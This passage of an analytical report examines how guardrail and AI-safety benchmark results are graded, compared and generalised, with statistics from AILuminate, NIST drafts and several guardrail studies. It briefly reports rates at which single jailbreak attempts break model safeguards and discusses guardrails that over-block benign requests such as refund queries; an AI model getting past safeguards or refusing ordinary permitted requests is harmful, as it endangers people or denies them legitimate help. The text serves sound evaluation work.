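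To compare results across such an update, a tester would have to run the old reference or the old chatbot on the new version. The tester could then multiply by the ratio between the two references, but this works only if the prompts and the grading are the same. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, every official score belongs to a specific release. MLCommons also requires advertisers who state a top-level grade to give the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, the system tested and the date they retrieved the result. A similar rule would make an advertisement for "43% fewer failures" much easier to check.

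The Very Good grade would also become redundant if the reference became safe enough for its rate to fall below 0.2%. Half of that rate would be less than 0.1%, so any chatbot that qualified for Very Good would already be Excellent.

#### Errors in the grading

MLCommons designed its graders to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag relatively many acceptable answers. It argues that the reference has the same bias, which greatly reduces the effect on grades. But shared false alarms still push ratios towards 1.

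Suppose the graders catch every violation but also flag 1% of acceptable answers. A reference with 1% real violations then appears to have 1.99%, and a chatbot with 0.2% appears to have 1.2%. The measured ratio is 0.60, which earns a grade of Good, while the true ratio is 0.20. The chatbot could not be graded Excellent even if it had no violations.

Chance can also change a chatbot's grade when its ratio is near a boundary. If the reference gives 120 violating answers out of 12,000 and the chatbot gives 60, the ratio is 0.5. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.37 to 0.68, so another sample of prompts could easily produce a different grade.

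#### What AILuminate can say about guardrails

In 2025, MLCommons said it had no plans to grade stand-alone guardrails. It does test chatbots that include them, and it counts a chatbot as a new system after any change that affects how it gets from prompt to answer. A guardrail maker could therefore have the same chatbot graded with and without the guardrail and divide the two rates of violating answers. The ratio would measure how much the guardrail reduces violating answers from the whole application, taking into account any overlap with the model's own refusals.

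AILuminate doesn't score usefulness, so it wouldn't measure a guardrail's false alarms. MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot could pass without producing anything useful, though it expects this to be rare. The problem is more realistic for a chatbot whose guardrail blocks too much. The safety test also covers only single prompts and general hazards, so it can't show whether a guardrail enforces a company's own refund policy.

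A draft AILuminate benchmark for jailbreaks measures how much worse a system performs under attack than on ordinary prompts. MLCommons doesn't name the systems it tested for the draft, so buyers can't use the results to choose a product.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by contrast, publishes absolute failure rates. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time and those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. Readers can calculate that Astra's rate is 75% lower than Neon's, or use any other model in the table as the reference. Adding a new model doesn't change the older rates. The tracker covers complete models and agents, but it doesn't isolate a guardrail's contribution.

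### Guidance on running and reporting tests

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices in this area are only beginning to emerge. Kristen Smith's (2026) summary of the draft, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, says that evaluators should publish confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure.

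In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network consists of government AI bodies from ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. The document mainly covers testing what models can do, and leaves out attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results, but much of it still applies to comparing a guardrail with a judge. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every system they compare, and should check automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Baselines should be validated and statistically robust.

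The guidance is less strict about prompts. Evaluators who want to measure what a model can do may need to adapt a prompt that works badly for that model, because the results would otherwise reveal little. By that standard, the results in *BARRED*, which uses a shared prompt, can show that the trained guardrail beats GPT-5-mini with that prompt, but not that it beats GPT-5-mini at its best. Under the guidance, evaluators who refine prompts between runs should record each change and its effect.

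#### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

NIST's second document, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes between two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Miller's standard errors apply to generalized accuracy.

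Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can be nearly the same but have very different uncertainty. If a guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same text and the labels are fixed, one run establishes its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy remains uncertain. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It may therefore be certain that a guardrail reduced failures by 43% on these 1,112 cases, but uncertain whether it would do the same on similar cases, which is what a buyer needs to know.

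NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression common in other sciences. For right-or-wrong answers, it typically estimates the log-odds of a correct answer from the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty. When its assumptions hold, it gives narrower confidence intervals than a simple average. NIST tried it on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

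The model also separates consistent errors on particular questions from errors that vary between runs. The AI systems that NIST studied averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. They tended to get each table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to each fallacy question varied more from run to run.

Running a reference judge several times and taking the majority verdict can remove inconsistent errors but not consistent ones. At one extreme, a judge has an independent 83% chance of being right on every case each time it runs. A majority of three runs would then be right 92% of the time, which is 55% fewer errors. At the other extreme, the judge is always wrong about the same 17% of cases, and voting changes nothing. A maker who compares a guardrail with a single run of an inconsistent judge may be reporting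 an improvement that the customer could get by running the judge three times.

NIST has also drafted a four-stage framework for organisations to build customised tests in place of one-size-fits-all ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This may suit companies whose guardrails enforce unusual policies, but will make results even harder to compare between companies.

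#### The rule from medical trials

Under CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials in medicine, authors should report both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. They should also report the result in each group and the precision of the estimated effect.

Under CONSORT, trials should also report harms in each group. For a guardrail, the closest equivalent is false alarms. A report that followed these rules for the human resources cases in Poly-Guard would replace "72% fewer missed violations" with the statement that Granite Guardian 3B missed 10.9% of violations and the GPT-4o judge missed 39.3%, a difference of 28.4 percentage points, but that Granite Guardian raised about 3.4 times as many false alarms.

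## Whether results hold on other data

A buyer who reads that a guardrail makes 50% fewer errors than a judge might expect the same error rate on their own data, the same percentage reduction, or at least fewer errors than the judge. In this invented example, the guardrail's error rate is half the judge's on the original test, and both systems are then tested on three harder datasets.

| | Judge's error rate | Guardrail's error rate | Change |
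|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20% | 10% | 50% fewer |
| Dataset 1 | 40% | 20% | 50% fewer |
| Dataset 2 | 40% | 30% | 25% fewer |
| Dataset 3 | 40% | 44% | 10% more |

The guardrail's error rate doesn't hold on any of the three datasets. The failure reduction holds only on dataset 1, and the ranking holds on datasets 1 and 2. Evidence that rankings are stable therefore doesn't show that an advertised percentage will hold on other data.

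### Error rates on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Young tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Qwen3Guard therefore made 79% fewer errors than the Granite model on the published prompts but 32% more on the new ones.

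A fall of 57 points is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points either way. But about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A permissive guardrail passes nearly all harmless prompts, so its accuracy drops when they make up a smaller share of the set, even if it catches harmful prompts at the same rate.

Young also gives each guardrail's accuracy on all the harmless prompts and on all the harmful ones, which is enough to estimate how many harmful prompts it caught in each set. The estimates for the new prompts are ranges, because they depend on how many of the ten new harmless prompts the guardrail passed.

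| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | About 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

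LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell 26 points, but it caught roughly the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of the drop comes from the change in the mix of prompts. For the first three guardrails, the share of harmful prompts caught also fell sharply.

A guardrail can be about as accurate on new prompts as on existing ones and still perform poorly on both. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and praises Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for the small gap between its two accuracy figures. But random guessing would have no gap, and its 50% accuracy on the new prompts would beat eight of the nine guardrails for which Young reports both figures. The Granite model is not much better than random guessing, since it catches about half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags about a third of the harmless ones.

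### Contamination, difficulty and disputed labels

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's fall may be due to contamination, meaning that its training data included the public prompts or close copies of them, but accepts that the study can't prove this. Guardrails' training data often has some overlap with benchmarks. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, notes that WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data overlapping with the benchmarks of the same names. But overlap doesn't always inflate a score much. For example, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's catch rate on Russian attacks barely changed without the overlapping cases.

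Guardrails may also do worse on the new prompts because those prompts are harder. The public prompts tend to be openly harmful, while many of the new ones come with a plausible innocent reason. A guardrail trained on neither set would probably do worse on the new one too.

Some of the new labels are also open to dispute. Young's examples from the new categories include a bereaved customer asking for a late refund and a person asking which household chemicals should never be mixed. Young expected guardrails to refuse 135 of the 145 new prompts, apparently including ones like these. A general safety guardrail has no reason to block a refund request unless someone gives it the shop's policy, and the person asking about chemicals wants ordinary safety advice. Young reports very high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89), but they may have agreed on a stricter policy than the guardrails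 were built to enforce.

Disputed labels probably can't explain the whole fall. Qwen3Guard caught about 40 of the 135 prompts and passed about 95. Even if 45 of those 95 should have passed, it would have caught only 40 of the remaining 90, or 44%, which is about half its rate on the public prompts. The study can't separate contamination from difficulty, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in source, style and labelling.

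### Repeated runs and a score that didn't reproduce

A result may not hold even on the same data. Hoover and colleagues ran each of their benchmarks two to six times with different random seeds. On every benchmark, the standard deviation of F1 was at most about half a point for DynaGuard-8B and at most 1.2 points for GPT-4o-mini. Some older guardrails varied far more. On DynaBench, the team's test of user-defined rules, WildGuard averaged 20.9 over six runs with a standard deviation of 18.6. A single run could easily have produced a score near zero or near 40.

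The team also reproduced all the published scores of NemoGuard, NVIDIA's guardrail, except its F1 on the WildGuard test, which was 77.5 in the original paper and 64.5 in the new runs. In some outputs, NemoGuard classified the user's message but not the chatbot's reply, which was the text being scored.

That difference reverses the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a judge that scored 75.4 on the same test. If the shortfall from 100 counts as failure, NemoGuard has 9% fewer failures than GPT-4o-mini by its published score and 44% more by the measured one. As with HiveTraceGuard-Pro's two test harnesses, a buyer can't trust a percentage that combines one paper's score for a guardrail with another paper's score for a judge.

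### Reductions against the same judge on seven datasets

On Poly-Guard, Granite Guardian's reduction in misses compared with a GPT-4o judge varied widely between domains. Hoover and colleagues' scores allow a similar comparison across separate datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table compares how far two guardrails fall short of a perfect F1 score with how far the judge does.

| Dataset | WildGuard's shortfall | DynaGuard-8B's shortfall |
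|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 58% smaller | 36% smaller |
| Aegis 2.0 | 22% smaller | 10% smaller |
| HarmBench | 15% smaller | 21% smaller |
| BeaverTails | 5% smaller | 12% smaller |
| SafeRLHF | Equal | 10% smaller |
| WildGuard | 5% larger | 22% smaller |
| DynaBench | 165% larger | 10% smaller |

WildGuard does best on XSTest, but on company-specific rules like those in DynaBench, its shortfall is more than twice the judge's. DynaGuard's largest advantage over the judge is smaller than WildGuard's, but its results vary much less across datasets. DynaGuard's training data included other cases from the Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuard and DynaBench datasets, so the remaining three datasets better test whether its advantage carries over. On those three, its shortfall is still 10% to 36% smaller than the judge's.

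DynaBench has 543 test dialogues. Half of its policies have ten or more rules, and the longest has 91. None of the rules appears in the training data, which makes it a fairer test of new policies than one that reuses rules. The researchers tested DynaGuard-8B on instructions from IFEval, a test of whether models follow directions such as formatting an answer as a list. The model's F1 was 72.7, almost the same as its 73.1 on DynaBench.

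DynaGuard-8B's error rate on DynaBench varied widely by kind of rule. It was wrong on 73% of the cases that tested policies requiring factual knowledge and 53% of those that required counting, but only 1.4% of those with industry-specific policies. A company whose rule requires counting, such as how often a customer has repeated a request, should therefore expect a much higher error rate than the overall average.

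Two systems can also rank in the same order on every dataset while the reduction in errors varies widely. Hu gave general language models about 200 cases from each of seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful, and asked them whether to flag each one. Gemma-2-9B made fewer errors than Mistral-7B on all seven, but the reduction, calculated from Hu's miss and false alarm rates, was 6% on XSTest, 16% on WildGuard and 48% on Aegis. A buyer could rely on the order of these two models but not on any one percentage.

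### A guardrail updated over three months

The cases that a guardrail faces also change over time. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a guardrail that Sangfor, a Shenzhen technology company, deployed on 30 March 2026. By June, 15 kinds of harmful input had turned up that the guardrail handled badly. A system of AI agents wrote training data for each kind and retrained the guardrail, fixing 14 of the 15 problems. The study covers six of these updates, which each took 16 to 24 hours.

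| Test data | Mean F1 at launch | Mean F1 after six updates | Reduction in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six new threats | 58.3 | 97.9 | 95% |
| Six public benchmarks | 85.3 | 86.8 | 10% |

The public benchmarks gave little sign that the original guardrail had serious gaps, or that the updates had closed them.

The 58.3 doesn't measure the guardrail's performance on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose threats that it had let through. Some of the gaps, such as requests for help with gambling, may be old ones that nobody had tested for, so the study doesn't show how fast threats change. The 97.9 may be slightly inflated, because each update trained the guardrail on synthetic examples of the same threats. The final version scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on three test sets that the researchers built from published attacks.

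An advertised figure for a product that changes this often should include the version and date, as MLCommons requires for its grades. Attackers who adapt to a particular guardrail can also raise its failure rate far above any rate measured on a fixed test.

### Stable rankings in image classification

The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from image classification. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that the field had used for about a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They drew images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. On ImageNet, the top model dropped to third and AlexNet stayed 64th.

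The researchers doubted that models had become too closely fitted to the old test images, because newer models had had more opportunity for this but lost less accuracy than older ones. The new images were probably slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest of the candidate images, accuracy rose almost to its original level.

Relative reductions were less stable than the order. PNASNet, the best model on the old ImageNet test, made 34% fewer errors there than a version of the older VGG-19 (17.1% against 25.8%). On the new test, it made 27% fewer (27.8% against 38.1%), although the absolute gap grew from 8.7 to 10.3 points. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to all the ImageNet models shows why. Rewritten for error rates, it is:

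new error rate = 1.11 × old error rate + 9.2 percentage points

The added 9.2 points are a larger share of a good model's errors than of a bad model's, so relative reductions are smaller on the new test. A model that cut errors from 20% to 10% on the old test, a 50% reduction, would be expected to cut them from 31.4% to 20.3% on the new one, a 35% reduction.

Later studies found similar patterns on data that differed more from the original. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for tasks that included satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some artificially altered images and for one dataset of tissue samples. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of what benchmark scores can support, concludes that ImageNet scores are good evidence of how models rank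 on other image-classification tasks but not of their absolute error rates. In one study it discusses, six learning methods that had improved results on ImageNet produced similar improvements when researchers trained and tested them on a different collection, ImageNot.

Guardrail rankings may well be less stable across datasets than image classifier rankings. The image classifiers in studies of ranking stability usually learn from the same training images and predict the same labels, whereas guardrail makers use different training data and define harm differently.

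### Rank correlations between guardrail tests

Few guardrail studies publish rank correlations, but Ming and colleagues' scores for eight guardrails that received no updates are enough to calculate one. The table shows each guardrail's average F1 on the six public benchmarks and its average on the six new threats.

| Guardrail | Public benchmarks | Rank | New threats | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
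|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.4 | 1 | 72.9 | 1 | 0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 86.9 | 2 | 57.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.6 | 3 | 66.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 84.7 | 4 | 58.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 83.2 | 5 | 57.4 | 5 | 0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 73.2 | 6 | 46.1 | 6 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.2 | 7 | 32.0 | 7 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 37.9 | 8 | 16.5 | 8 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For *n* systems without ties, it is:

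1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 6 / (8 × 63) = 0.93

The correlation is high, but the bottom three guardrails account for much of it. Their makers built them mainly for English, and much of the test data is in Chinese. Among the other five, which a buyer would find harder to choose between, the correlation is 0.70.

Guardrails can rank very differently on two individual benchmarks. The same eight guardrails' results on Aegis and OpenAI Moderation, two of the six public benchmarks, have a correlation of −0.24. LlamaGuard-3-8B comes seventh on Aegis and first on OpenAI Moderation. The two benchmarks' labels probably differ in strictness, since Qwen3Guard did better on Aegis in its strict mode and better on OpenAI Moderation in its loose mode.

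Hu's results follow the same pattern. Leaving out any one of the seven datasets didn't change the ranking of five language models by average F1, which is a correlation of 1. But the averages in each comparison share six datasets. Ranking the models by error rate on each dataset separately gives a correlation of −0.10 between XSTest and BeaverTails. OLMo-2-7B comes second on XSTest and last on BeaverTails, where it misses 94% of the harmful cases.

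Across the nine guardrails in Young's study, the correlation between accuracy on the public prompts and accuracy on the new ones is only 0.10. This is partly because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. The correlation rises to about 0.6 when the guardrails are ranked by the estimated share of harmful prompts they caught. That estimate assumes each guardrail passed the new harmless prompts at its usual rate. Both correlations are very uncertain because there are so few guardrails.

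The rankings of general language models also change with the task. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that models typically moved by six or seven places between rankings on tests of common sense and rankings on practical tasks. Some of this movement may reflect how much practice each model has had with a task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that model rankings on two sets of maths problems were quite different at first, but much more similar after every model had practised on the task being tested.

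The same may be true of guardrails, since those that Mo and colleagues trained on GuardZoo reached nearly equal accuracy. A company that plans to train a guardrail on its own cases should compare the candidates after training, because training may change their ranking.
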